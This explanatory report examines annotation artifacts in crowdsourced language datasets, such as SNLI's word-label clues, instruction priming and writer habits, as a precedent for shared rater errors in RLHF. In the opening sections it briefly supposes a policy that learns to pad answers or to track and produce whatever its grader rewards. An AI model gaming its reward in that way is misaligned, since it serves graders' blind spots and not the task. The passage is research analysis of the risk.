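# Annotation artifacts in crowdsourced language datasets as a precedent for correlated labeler errors in reinforcement learning

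## Crowdsourced datasets, labels and rewards

An annotation artifact is a pattern, left in a dataset's examples by the way they were collected, that lets a model predict the correct answer without doing the task. In the late 2010s, researchers on language understanding found this problem in examples they had paid large numbers of online workers to write, which they used both to train and to test models. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed that the workers' shared writing habits let a simple text classifier pick the right answer for about two thirds of one large dataset from only half of each example.

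Developers of language models now also rely on people to compare a model's answers, and reinforcement learning pushes the model towards the kind of answer people prefer. Those people may also share habits and blind spots. What, if anything, do the artifacts in crowdsourced datasets suggest about their judgments?

### Writing to a label

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails or contradicts another, the hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, and contradicts it if the hypothesis must then be false. Otherwise the label is neutral. Gururangan and colleagues give the example premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." It entails "There are at least three people on a loading dock" and contradicts "A woman is not taking money for any of her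 sticks". The hypothesis "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" is neutral, because it may or may not be true. Researchers valued the task because it seems to require little beyond understanding what sentences mean. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) lists quantification, tense, belief and ambiguity among the things a model must handle to do it.

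The bamboo example comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). The main hand-labeled NLI collections before it had fewer than a thousand examples each, far too few to train a neural network. SNLI has 570,152 pairs. To reach that size, the team hired about 2,500 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write the hypotheses.

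Each worker saw a photo's caption, which served as the premise, but not the photo. The worker then wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. The instructions gave an example. For two dogs running through a field, a true caption could mention animals outdoors, a possible one could have puppies running to catch a stick, and a false one could have the pets sitting on a couch. Because every worker had to write all three captions, the three labels came out in nearly equal numbers.

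In this procedure the label comes first, and a person then writes text to fit it. A dataset made this way is an elicited dataset. The more familiar meaning of "labeling" is the opposite order, in which a person reads existing text and chooses a label for it. This difference will matter in the discussion of people who judge a model's answers.

Williams and colleagues used the same procedure to build their Multi-Genre corpus (MultiNLI), but with more varied text. SNLI rarely involves tense or belief, because its photo captions describe concrete scenes. MultiNLI takes its premises from ten genres, including government reports, telephone conversations, travel guides, fiction and the report of the 9/11 Commission, and 387 workers wrote the hypotheses for about 433,000 pairs. Only five of the genres appear in the training data; the other five are for testing models on unfamiliar kinds of text.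 The wording of the instructions varied slightly by genre, but workers always filled in the same three fields, one per label.

Crowd workers also wrote much of the data for question answering. They had a part in 37 of the 60 datasets covered by the survey *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2021). In extractive question answering, the answer is a stretch of a given passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) had workers read a paragraph of Wikipedia, write up to five questions about it and highlight the shortest answer to each. For "What causes precipitation to fall?" the answer is "gravity". In multiple-choice question answering, the model picks from a list. *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) gave workers a concept such as "river" and three related ones, "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley", and had them write questions that only one of the three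 would answer. Workers then added two more wrong answers to each question, one from a knowledge base and one they made up. In both formats the person who wrote the question also chose the answer, so workers' habits could shape the data much as they can in NLI.

### Fitting labels and earning rewards

Models learn from such data by supervised learning. In the formulation of Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, the learner receives pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is the output that belongs to it. For NLI, x is a premise together with its hypothesis and y is the label. The learner searches for a rule h that makes the expected loss as small as possible:

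Σ D(x) · L(y, h(x))

D(x) is the probability of input x, and the loss L is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. In practice the learner uses the average loss over its training examples. The loss doesn't depend on how h arrives at an output. If the word "not" appears with the contradiction label often enough, a rule that checks for "not" will lower the loss, and so will a rule that compares the two sentences. A shortcut is a simple rule that scores well on the training data without doing the task.

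Reinforcement learning suits problems where nobody can supply the right output but somebody can score attempts. Barto and Dietterich compare it to walking around with a mobile phone in search of a good signal. Each reading shows how strong the signal is at the current spot, but not where it is strongest or which way to go next. Formally, the learner looks for the point x* that maximizes an unknown reward function R. The learner chooses which points to try, whereas in supervised learning they come from a fixed source. Its success depends on the reward at the point where it ends up, rather than on accuracy averaged over all points.

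For a language model, an attempt is a whole response to a prompt. The model acts as the policy by giving each possible response a probability, and training raises the probability of responses that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, known as RLHF. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then ask raters to choose the best of two or more responses to the same prompt, and train a reward model to predict those choices. Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model's scores.

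A reward model turns choices into numbers. Developers often make one, according to the survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its output layer with one that produces a single score, r. The usual assumption is that raters prefer response A to response B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If the scores are equal, raters should choose A half the time, and if A's score is 2 higher, they should choose it about 88% of the time. Training adjusts r to match these probabilities to the recorded choices as closely as possible. This is supervised learning again, with the raters' choices as labels, so any problem that labels can cause in a classifier can also occur here.

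In Liu and colleagues' running example, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One response is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking recent sources because political positions can change. The second response won, which was sensible, but the record contains only the choice and not the reason for it. A reward model can fit that choice equally well by giving higher scores to accurate answers, to longer ones or to more cautious ones.

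In the last step, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy to raise the average score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Another language model can compare responses in place of the raters, and in mathematics and programming an automatic checker can often decide whether an answer is correct. This report uses "grader" for whatever assigns the reward. Checkers now do part of the grading, and Lambert treats RLHF as one component of a longer training process, the one that mostly shapes style and preferences that are hard to quantify. A checker for arithmetic is unlikely to favor long answers. But Liu and colleagues point out that such checks capture only a narrow notion of quality, which leaves helpfulness, tone and much of safety to graders that can have such biases.

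### Artifact, shared error, random error

An annotation artifact differs from other labeling faults because no label is wrong. The sentence about the woman who takes no money for her sticks does contradict its premise. But workers used negation so often when they needed a contradiction that the word "not" predicts the label. Gururangan and colleagues stress that artifacts do not make any particular example incorrect. The skew is in the sample as a whole, so someone who checked the dataset one pair at a time would find nothing to correct.

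A shared labeling error is a mistake that many labelers make in the same direction. Bowman and colleagues discuss a pair of sentences that each report the sinking of a boat, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they are about the same event, and are neutral if they may be about two. Suppose that the rules of some dataset allow for two events, and that most workers picture one boat anyway. They will then answer "contradiction" where the correct label is neutral, and they will do it for every pair of that kind. A model trained on their labels learns the wrong rule and scores well with it. (In SNLI the designers reduced this particular risk by having both sentences describe the same scene.)

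Random labeling errors don't consistently favor one label. In one SNLI pair, the premise is "An older and younger man smiling" and the hypothesis is that two men are laughing at cats on the floor. Four of the five annotators chose neutral and one chose entailment. If the entailment label was a mistake, a mistake on another pair could just as easily go the other way. Barto and Dietterich mean this kind of error when they describe labels from a human judge who makes "occasional errors".

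The label checks for SNLI and MultiNLI were good at catching random error. Four more workers labeled a portion of the pairs, and the final label was the one chosen by at least three of the five people, including the worker who wrote the pair. If each of the five independently gets one pair in ten wrong, three or more will be wrong together on fewer than one pair in a hundred. But if all five misread the same tenth of the pairs, the vote confirms every mistake. The vote overruled the writer on 6.8% of the checked pairs in SNLI and 5.6% in MultiNLI, and about 2% in each had no majority. Both papers presented the high agreement as a sign of quality, which was fair for random error. But agreement could not expose errors that all five people shared, or artifacts, because pairs with artifacts are labeled correctly.

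An annotator's writing habit can be regular without being shared by others. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested for such individual habits. Giving a model the identity of each example's writer as an extra input raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. They then tested models on small groups of writers whose work was absent from the training data. On OpenBookQA, which had 84 writers, one of whom wrote 24% of the examples, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with a random split. On MultiNLI it changed by less than five points in either direction. Geva and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI's size and more even spread of work explain the difference. They propose using different writers for the training and test sets. This would expose the habits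 of one prolific worker but do little about a habit that hundreds of workers share, because the new writers would have it too.

The feedback that trains a policy can have all of these faults. Raters make random mistakes and have individual quirks, and they can also share biases. Lambert lists length bias among the known difficulties of RLHF, and Liu and colleagues describe repetitive or overly verbose outputs that score well under the reward model although people judge them poorly. Annotators' shared habits became shortcuts in classifiers, so the question is whether errors shared by graders lead to something similar in a policy.

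A modest claim is that shared labeler errors teach a policy a particular trick, such as padding its answers, that its graders overrate. A much stronger claim is that shared errors produce a grader-tracking policy, one that works out what its grader will reward and produces that, on new tasks as well as the ones it trained on. Random errors give such a policy little to follow. The dataset evidence is mostly about examples that are labeled correctly but contain clues to the label, and about models that classify examples other people wrote. Under reinforcement learning, the reward itself may be wrong, and the model writes the text that the grader scores. Some of the dataset evidence may still carry over, but how much depends on what the workers' habits were and why so many people had the same ones.

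## How writing habits become clues to the label

A worker who wants to write SNLI hypotheses quickly can use a different shortcut for each of the three labels. The SNLI sentences quoted below come from several workers.

### Three quick ways to write a hypothesis

The surest way to write a sentence that follows from a premise is to leave information out. Given "A soccer game with multiple males playing", a worker wrote "Some men are playing a sport". Gururangan and colleagues found general words like these throughout SNLI's entailed hypotheses, including "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which workers probably used in place of words such as "dog", "guitar" and "beach". Workers also replaced exact numbers with "at least" or "various", and men and women with "person" or "human". Some seem to have just deleted words. In 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses, every word appears in the premise,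 compared with 0.2% for the other two labels.

To write a sentence that might be true, the worker has to add a detail that the caption leaves open. Given a caption about a smiling woman in a costume holding an umbrella, one worker wrote about a happy woman in a fairy costume. Workers can add details with adjectives like "tall", "sad" and "popular", or with superlatives like "first" and "favorite". They can also add a reason for an action. Captions rarely explain why people do things, so they neither confirm nor rule out almost any purpose a worker might add. Gururangan and colleagues think this is why "because" is associated with the neutral label.

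Bowman and colleagues noticed that workers kept their hypotheses about as short as they could while still making the label clear, mostly around seven words, compared with an average of 14 for the premises. Neutral hypotheses tend to be longer because they include added details. Half of SNLI's neutral hypotheses have nine or more tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. Half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed. The difference is smaller in MultiNLI, possibly because its genres are more varied.

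A worker can write a false sentence by denying something or replacing it with something incompatible. Denial produces words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". In one MultiNLI pair, a speaker recalls that someone noticed something and that it was really funny, and the worker wrote that no one noticed and it wasn't funny at all. Replacement produces stock situations. For a caption about a man inspecting a uniform, a worker wrote "The man is sleeping", which would contradict almost any caption about a man doing something. Similarly, "naked" contradicts any description of clothes, and "cat" is probably common because so many of the photos show dogs.

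Bowman and colleagues saw a few workers reuse one sentence for many captions, and the help page for workers included a rule against it. But many workers could each think of the same word, such as "sleeping", without breaking that rule.

### Guessing the label from the hypothesis

A hypothesis-only classifier is a model trained to predict the label from the hypothesis, without the premise. If workers wrote in the same way for every label, it could do no better than guess. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier that represents a sentence by its words and its pairs of neighboring words. Always choosing the most common label would be right for 34.3% of SNLI's test pairs. FastText was right for 67.0%. On MultiNLI it reached 53.9% in the genres it had trained on and 52.3% in the unfamiliar ones, where guessing gets about 35%. Two other kinds of classifier gave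 similar results. The small loss on unfamiliar genres suggests that the MultiNLI clues had more to do with how workers wrote than with what they wrote about. (Gururangan and colleagues also used the classifier's mistakes to pick out a harder set of test pairs.)

To find the words behind these results, they computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each word with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

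The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were unrelated. The score is zero for an unrelated pair and rises as the word becomes more typical of the label.

A word that occurs only twice, both times in contradictions, gets the highest possible score. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count before computing the scores, so that the top words are both reasonably common and concentrated in one label. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) counts words in about 134,000 of SNLI's training pairs. "Sleeping" occurred 1,747 times, 84% of them in contradictions, and "occupied" occurred 15 times, 80% of them in entailments. With three equally common labels and natural logarithms, their raw scores are 0.92 and 0.88. After the addition, "sleeping" still scores 0.83, but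 "occupied" drops to 0.06.

These are some of the strongest clues in Proebsting and Poliak's counts. A word unrelated to any label would have a share of about 33%.

| Word in the hypothesis | Label it goes with | Share of its uses with that label | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | entailment | 95% | 128 |
| least | entailment | 92% | 78 |
| tall | neutral | 85% | 418 |
| vacation | neutral | 94% | 141 |
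| sleeping | contradiction | 84% | 1,747 |
| Nobody | contradiction | 93% | 592 |
| couch | contradiction | 81% | 477 |

None of these words is common. Even "sleeping" appears in only about 3% of contradictions. When Proebsting and Poliak trained a simple classifier on just the ten most informative words, it barely beat guessing on SNLI. A classifier reaches 67% by combining many small clues, which fits Gururangan and colleagues' view that workers used a range of strategies. Individual clues are also unreliable. A MultiNLI worker given a line about 8 million in relief for emergency housing wrote that the money was still not enough, and that hypothesis is neutral despite the "not".

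### Copying the example

One possible reason so many workers used the same tricks is the example about two dogs in SNLI's instructions. The true sentence, "There are animals outdoors", contains two of the words most closely tied to entailment and omits the number of dogs. The possibly true sentence adds a purpose, with puppies running "to catch a stick". The false sentence puts the pets on a couch, and "couch" is associated with contradiction in the table above. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the example likely primed the workers.

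This is plausible but hard to establish from SNLI alone, since every worker had the same instructions. "Outdoors" is also a natural word for anyone writing a safe statement about a beach photo. And the example doesn't explain the use of negative words, because its false sentence has none.

In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied how the examples in instructions influenced what crowdworkers wrote for 14 datasets, most of them for question answering. The original instructions contained 8.4 examples per task on average. The researchers searched these examples for recurring phrases of two or more words, merged phrases with similar meanings, and took the most frequent as each dataset's dominant pattern. On average, 72.7% of a dataset's instruction examples fitted its dominant pattern, as did 60.5% of the questions that workers then wrote.

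In MC-TACO, a dataset about time, all three examples in the instructions for questions on the duration of events began with "how long", and so did 87.6% of the collected questions. Workers could have asked "What is the duration of" or "For how much time" instead. In Quoref, which tests whether a model can work out who or what a passage refers to, about 36% of the examples asked for a name with a phrase like "What is the name", as did nearly 60% of the collected questions. In four other datasets, the pattern was also more common in the training questions than in the instructions. Quoref and these four tended to have more instruction examples than the rest, so providing more examples didn't prevent the copying.

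Some of this overlap would exist without any copying. For several datasets the dominant pattern is "what" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did", and many English questions start that way. Parmar and colleagues reply that datasets for similar tasks have different dominant patterns, and that each dataset's pattern matches its own instructions. They admit that they can't measure how far the collected questions differ from natural ones, because they know of no dataset of complex questions that people asked naturally.

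Their most direct evidence is a small experiment. They asked graduate students in language processing to write five questions for the MC-TACO duration task and five for Quoref, both with and without examples in the instructions. Ten students responded. "How long" made up 68% of the duration questions with examples and 38% without. For Quoref, the share of "What is the name" was 32% with examples and 8% without. Without examples, the number of distinct question patterns rose from four to ten for MC-TACO and from five to nine for Quoref. The sample was only ten graduate students rather than paid crowdworkers, so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight, but the differences are large and agree with the 14 datasets. The 38% also indicates how often people write "how long" merely because the task is about durations.

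Parmar and colleagues then measured how the patterns affect test scores on seven of the datasets. They trained the base and large versions of two pretrained language models, T5 and BART, and scored them separately on test questions with and without the dominant pattern. The table gives the average drop in score on questions without the pattern, as a percentage of the score on questions with it.

| Training questions | T5 base | T5 large | BART base | BART large |
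|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with the pattern | 24.5% | 8.3% | 27.9% | 22.2% |
| All | 7.1% | 2.6% | 10.5% | 10.4% |

They conclude that large models are generally less sensitive to the patterns. The T5 figures support this, but less clearly than the table suggests. The T5 base column includes DROP, a dataset of questions about numbers, for which they used a different model, and the T5 large column leaves it out. Without DROP, the drops for T5 base are about 16% and 10%. Size helps BART little, and not at all once it has trained on all the questions.

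In the first row, lack of practice clearly matters. On DROP, the model scored 75.7 on questions with the pattern and 31.8 on questions without it, but after training on all the questions it scored 78.9 on those without the pattern. The second row is harder to interpret, since questions without the pattern may be more difficult.

Copying an example's wording creates a clue to the label only if the wording differs between labels. If nearly every question in a dataset starts with "how long", the dataset is narrow, but the phrase doesn't reveal which duration is correct. The SNLI instructions had a separate example for each label, so workers who copied all three would use different wording for each label, and a classifier can use that difference to predict the label.

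### The same writer, a different assignment

Even when writers aren't shown the same example, the assignment can change how they write. *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) showed this with the story cloze task, a test of common sense in which a model reads the first four sentences of a story and picks the right ending from two. In one story, John likes a girl at work, acts silly to get her attention and confesses that he is trying to make her like him. The right ending says she is charmed and gives him a second chance, and the wrong one says "John was happy about being rejected."

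Mechanical Turk workers wrote the endings for three assignments. Some wrote whole five-sentence stories, which supplied the original endings. Others read the first four sentences of such a story and wrote both a right and a wrong ending. Since the same person wrote both, differences between authors couldn't distinguish right endings from wrong ones. The designers had also tried nine simple methods on the task, and all did about as well as chance.

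Schwartz and colleagues trained a classifier on single endings, without the stories. It used the length of the ending, short sequences of characters, and word sequences in which part-of-speech tags replaced nouns, verbs and other content words. Chance was 50% in each comparison. The classifier distinguished right from wrong endings 64.5% of the time, original from right endings 68.5%, and original from wrong endings 75.6%. When choosing between the two endings of the same story, as in the test, it was correct 72.4% of the time, 2.3 points below the best system at the time.

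Original endings averaged 11 words, right endings 8.75 and wrong endings 8.47. Wrong endings also had fewer pronouns than the other two kinds, had more negative words such as "hates", and were more likely to start with a name. Schwartz and colleagues compare writing wrong endings to lying, which other researchers have linked to shorter sentences and fewer pronouns, and suggest that each assignment puts the writer in a different state of mind. They say this needs further study, and the classifier's results show only that the styles differ.

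The comparison between right and wrong story endings is useful for NLI because the same worker wrote both for the same story in one sitting, and only the requested label changed. An SNLI worker's situation was very similar. The habits that came with each label were common enough for a classifier trained on some endings to recognize them in others. A habit peculiar to one annotator would not have helped the classifier much.

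Clearer instructions may reduce the problem. For COPA, another test of common sense, the designers told workers to keep their sentences as brief as possible and to avoid names and slang. The classifier reached only 53.2% on COPA, though this may be partly because the dataset has just 1,000 examples. Schwartz and colleagues also suggest asking people to rate existing sentences instead of writing new ones. Raters who compare a language model's answers already work this way, so their own writing habits can't show up in the text. They could still pick up a shared preference from the examples in their guidelines.

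### Writing in a hurry

Gururangan and colleagues suggest that the artifacts may have arisen because workers adopted rules of thumb to write hypotheses quickly. Employers on Mechanical Turk pay by the task, so a worker who finishes sooner earns more per hour. The short hypotheses in SNLI fit this explanation. *Blind Spots and Biases* (Gautam and Srinath, 2024), a review of research on annotators, lists workers who submit careless labels for money among the causes of bad data. But the NLI workers didn't need to be careless to produce artifacts, because someone who writes "The man is sleeping" has done exactly what the instructions asked.

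Language models aren't paid for their work, but the hypotheses they write also contain clues to the label. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B nearly the same instructions that the SNLI workers received, and collected hypotheses for a third of the training captions. They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers built on BERT, a pretrained language model, which labeled 86% to 96% of the models' hypotheses correctly, compared with 72% of the human ones. Some of the clues were familiar, such as general words for entailment and negation for contradiction. In Llama 2's output, 95% of the uses of "catch" were in neutral hypotheses, and the word comes from an example about puppies and a stick in the instructions. For a caption about two women hiking, GPT-4's contradiction was that they were swimming in a pool, a phrase that occurs more than 10,000 times in its hypotheses. A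 classifier trained on the human hypotheses labeled 88% of GPT-4's correctly, a higher share than for the human ones.

A single model wrote each of these datasets, while a crowd of workers wrote SNLI, so it's not surprising that the models were more repetitive. The models had also learned to write from human text, perhaps including SNLI itself, although their hypotheses shared few words with the originals and a manual check of thousands found no sign of paraphrasing. With those reservations, the results indicate that the assignment and its example are enough to produce many of the same clues without any pressure to finish. Hurry may well have strengthened the human habits, but none of these studies varied workers' pay or the time they had.

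## Why shared habits persist as a dataset grows

SNLI has more than half a million pairs, but a dataset's size evens out chance patterns and not the habits of the people who wrote it. If a word appears in a few too many contradictions by chance, another hundred thousand pairs will correct the imbalance. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) uses a few lines of arithmetic to show why the habits persist.

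### A dataset without clues

"Competency Problems: On Finding and Removing Artifacts in Language Data" defines a competency problem as one in which no single feature of the input, such as the presence of one word, gives any information about the label. With two labels, every word should appear with each label half the time, and with NLI's three labels, a third of the time. The name comes from the idea that people can understand almost any well-formed sentence in their own language. A competent reader of film reviews knows that "amazing" can follow a negation or be sarcastic, and doesn't classify a review by that word alone.

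In real reviews, "amazing" usually goes with praise, and Gardner and colleagues accept that a system built only to sort reviews should use it. They are concerned about tests of understanding. If one word is enough to classify most examples correctly, a high score doesn't show that the model understood the rest of the sentence.

### Throwing examples away

Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer as someone who discards examples. The writer draws an example from a source that meets the standard. If the example contains a certain word and has label 0, the writer rejects it with probability r and draws again. The writer keeps everything else. Gardner and colleagues don't claim that anyone writes this way, only that the result resembles what many human biases produce.

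Suppose the source yields 200 examples containing the word, 100 with each label, and r is 0.5. The writer keeps all 100 examples with label 1 and about 50 of the others, so the word now goes with label 1 in 100 cases out of 150, or 66.7%. In general,

p(label 1 | word) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

The share of the word's examples that have label 1 is 1 / (2 − r), which is 50% when r is 0 and approaches 100% as r approaches 1. Gardner and colleagues also account for the redraws. If the word appears in a fraction f of the source's examples, it appears with label 1 in a fraction f / (2 − fr) of the final dataset, and with either label in a fraction (2f − fr) / (2 − fr). Dividing the first by the second removes f and gives 1 / (2 − r) again, so the share doesn't depend on how common the word is or how many examples the dataset contains.

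More examples make the measurement more precise but don't change the expected share. Among n examples with the word, the observed share varies around p = 1 / (2 − r) with variance p(1 − p)/n, which equals (1 − r) / ((2 − r)² n). (The paper prints this with the fraction squared, apparently by mistake, since at r = 0 that would give 1/(16n) instead of the 1/(4n) used in its own test.) With r at 0.5, the expected share is 66.7%, and the standard deviation is 4.7 percentage points for 100 examples and 0.47 for 10,000.

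To detect such a habit, Gardner and colleagues compare the observed share p̂ with the share p₀ that an unbiased dataset would have:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Chance would produce a z near zero, and a large z is strong evidence of bias. For two labels, p₀ is 0.5. The table gives the expected z for a strong habit and a very weak one.

| Uses of the word | r = 0.5 (share 66.7%) | r = 0.02 (share 50.5%) |
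|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 333 | 10 |

Gardner and colleagues conclude that larger datasets will deviate from the standard more and more. This conclusion depends on their definition of an artifact as a statistically detectable deviation. In the table, the deviations become easier to detect as the dataset grows, but the shares stay the same. A random quarter of SNLI's training data has far fewer words that fail the test than the whole set, although the same people wrote both.

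### Testing every word in SNLI

SNLI has about 28,000 different words. If each is tested, some will look suspicious by luck, so Gardner and colleagues divided a 1% significance level by the number of words. A word then needs a z-score of about 5 to be significant. A word that occurs 100 times reaches that score if about 57% of its uses go with one label, while 36% is enough for a word that occurs 10,000 times.

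The word counts in the previous section show how this test differs from ranking by PMI, which depends only on the share. "Sleeping" has a z of about 45, while the rare "occupied" has a z of 3.8 and doesn't pass, so the counts don't need to be adjusted first.

The test also detects very common words that PMI ranks low because they are only slightly associated with a label. "For" and "to" have the highest z for the neutral label, and "there" has the highest for entailment. "For" and "to" probably rank high because workers added purposes to sentences to make them neutral.

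Later researchers have used the test less strictly. *ToMATO* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether models can work out what characters think, counts a word in the answer options as biased if its z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. By that measure, 1.16% of its words are biased, compared with 3.34% to 6.04% in three other benchmarks. But this cutoff flags up to about 5% of words by chance, so the percentages are weak evidence of whether the writers had shared habits.

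Models also appear to learn the slight correlations between words and labels. Gardner and colleagues tested a model trained on SNLI by giving it one word at a time, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a model trained on RTE, an older NLI dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points.

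They admit that nobody would write a one-word input, and that a model may treat the same word differently inside a sentence. The groups of 50 also mix words that lean slightly toward a label with words that lean strongly, like "nobody", so the averages don't isolate the weak clues. The neutral result comes closest to isolating them, because its two words with the highest z are "for" and "to".

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tested models on ordinary sentences. In SNLI's training data, 2,368 examples with "nobody" are contradictions and 13 are not. They listed the 50 words most strongly tied to each label, then split the test examples containing those words by whether they had the word's usual label. Three models trained on SNLI were more accurate on the examples with the usual label, and the probability of a gap that large arising by chance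 was below one in 10¹⁶. On another dataset, whose word clues are weaker, the evidence was mixed. Because they left out very common words, their result confirms that models use the stronger clues in real sentences but doesn't show whether models also use words like "to".

### Words that should predict the label

Some words correlate with a label for good reason. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses the review sentence "the pizza was amazing" as an example. If reviewers tend to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the judgment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Dataset builders want to remove clues like "pizza", but the competency standard treats both words alike.

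Eisenstein also shows that real text could rarely meet the standard. "Delicious" would be uninformative only if reviewers negated half of their sentences. If they negate one sentence in ten, whatever their opinion, and positive and negative reviews are equally common, 90% of the sentences with a favorable adjective will be positive, even though nobody is biased. He concludes that counts alone can't identify a harmful correlation, and that doing so requires knowledge of the task.

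Negation in NLI is a harder case. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, consider the premise that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". Nobody could choose the label without knowing whether "not" is there, so a good model has to use the word, and goes wrong only if it ignores the rest of the sentence. They call "not" necessary for the label but not sufficient. They add that workers' inclination to negate the premise also contributes to the correlation between negation and the label, which therefore reflects both a habit and a fact about English.

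A third objection is that some correlations are useful defaults. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) point out in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader with no other information should assume they are. A model could not learn this from a dataset that made happiness and unhappiness equally likely.

These objections are convincing against the claim that every correlation between a word and a label is spurious. They don't affect the argument about size. If a word would naturally go with label 1 in a fraction q of cases, the same rejection rule gives

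q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − r))

With q at 0.9 and r at 0.5, the share is 94.7%, again regardless of the dataset's size. Without knowing q, nobody can tell how much of that 94.7% is habit. This hardly matters for words like "cat" and "sleeping", whose meanings give no reason to expect a contradiction.

### Adding people instead of examples

A bigger dataset may have more writers as well as more examples. Suppose half the workers discard some of a word's uses with label 0, as before, and the other half discard just as many with label 1. If both groups use the word equally often, 66.7% of the first group's examples containing it have label 1, compared with 33.3% of the second group's. Across both groups, the figure is 50%.

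Opposite leans partly cancel even when the groups are unequal in size. With a 60–40 split, the pooled share is 53.3%. That is a much weaker clue, but 10,000 uses would still give a z-score of 6.7. If workers lean equally strongly but in random directions, the pooled share typically differs from 50% by 16.7 points divided by the square root of the number of workers, or about 1.7 points for 100 workers. Collecting more examples from the same 100 people would not reduce that difference.

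Gardner and colleagues make the same point less formally. Recruiting more annotators removes habits that are unrelated from person to person but leaves the ones people share. They name social biases, ordinary word frequencies and the instructions given to everyone as causes of shared habits, and they expect any group of workers to have both kinds of habit. Parmar and colleagues measured the effect of the instructions.

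Common ways of thinking are another likely source of shared habits. In an experiment by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, more than 70% of people thought more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter. The opposite is true, but words that begin with K are easier to recall. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) looked for signs of such mental shortcuts in 1,225 multiple-choice questions that 73 workers wrote about Wikipedia passages. A worker might list the correct answer first because it came to mind first, or take it from the opening or closing sentence of the passage.

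In one study, workers who showed more signs of using shortcuts also tended to do worse on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, and their questions were easier for models that saw only part of the input. The correlations were moderate and the study covered one task. Still, new recruits would probably use many of the same shortcuts, because these reflect how people think in general.

### Recognizing the writer

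Opposite habits cancel out only for a model that can't tell the writers apart. In the example with two equal groups, a model given the word but not the writer can be right at most 50% of the time. A model that can also identify the group can answer 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, and be right 66.7% of the time. The word's pooled z is zero, so the test above would not detect any problem with the dataset.

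Experiments by Geva and colleagues indicate that this happens in practice. Including who wrote each example in BERT's input raised its accuracy on OpenBookQA and MultiNLI. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 55.3%, a gain that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12).

They then removed the identifiers and trained BERT to name the writer from the text alone, choosing among the five most productive workers and "other". They scored each worker with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the worker's examples that the model found with the share of its attributions that were right. Scores were between 0.76 and 0.91 for CommonsenseQA's top five workers, 0.8 for OpenBookQA's most prolific writer, and below 0.5 for all five MultiNLI workers. A model can often recognize a prolific writer without any identifier, and could use that writer's habits to guess the answer.

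Learning a writer's habits helps a model only on examples from writers in its training data, which fits the large drop in accuracy on unfamiliar writers in OpenBookQA. The same comparison for CommonsenseQA was too noisy to interpret, with accuracy ranging from 9.5 points lower to 6.5 points higher across five small groups.

Models might do worse on an unfamiliar writer's questions because those questions are harder. Geva and colleagues tested this by holding out all the examples by one prolific worker, then moving 10%, 20% or 30% of them into the training set and removing other examples to keep its size constant. If the questions were just harder, this should make little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the top five workers after the model had seen a small number of their examples. On MultiNLI it barely moved, which suggests that difficulty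 explains most of the differences there. The test doesn't separate a worker's style from the subjects they like to write about, so part of the gain may come from the subjects.

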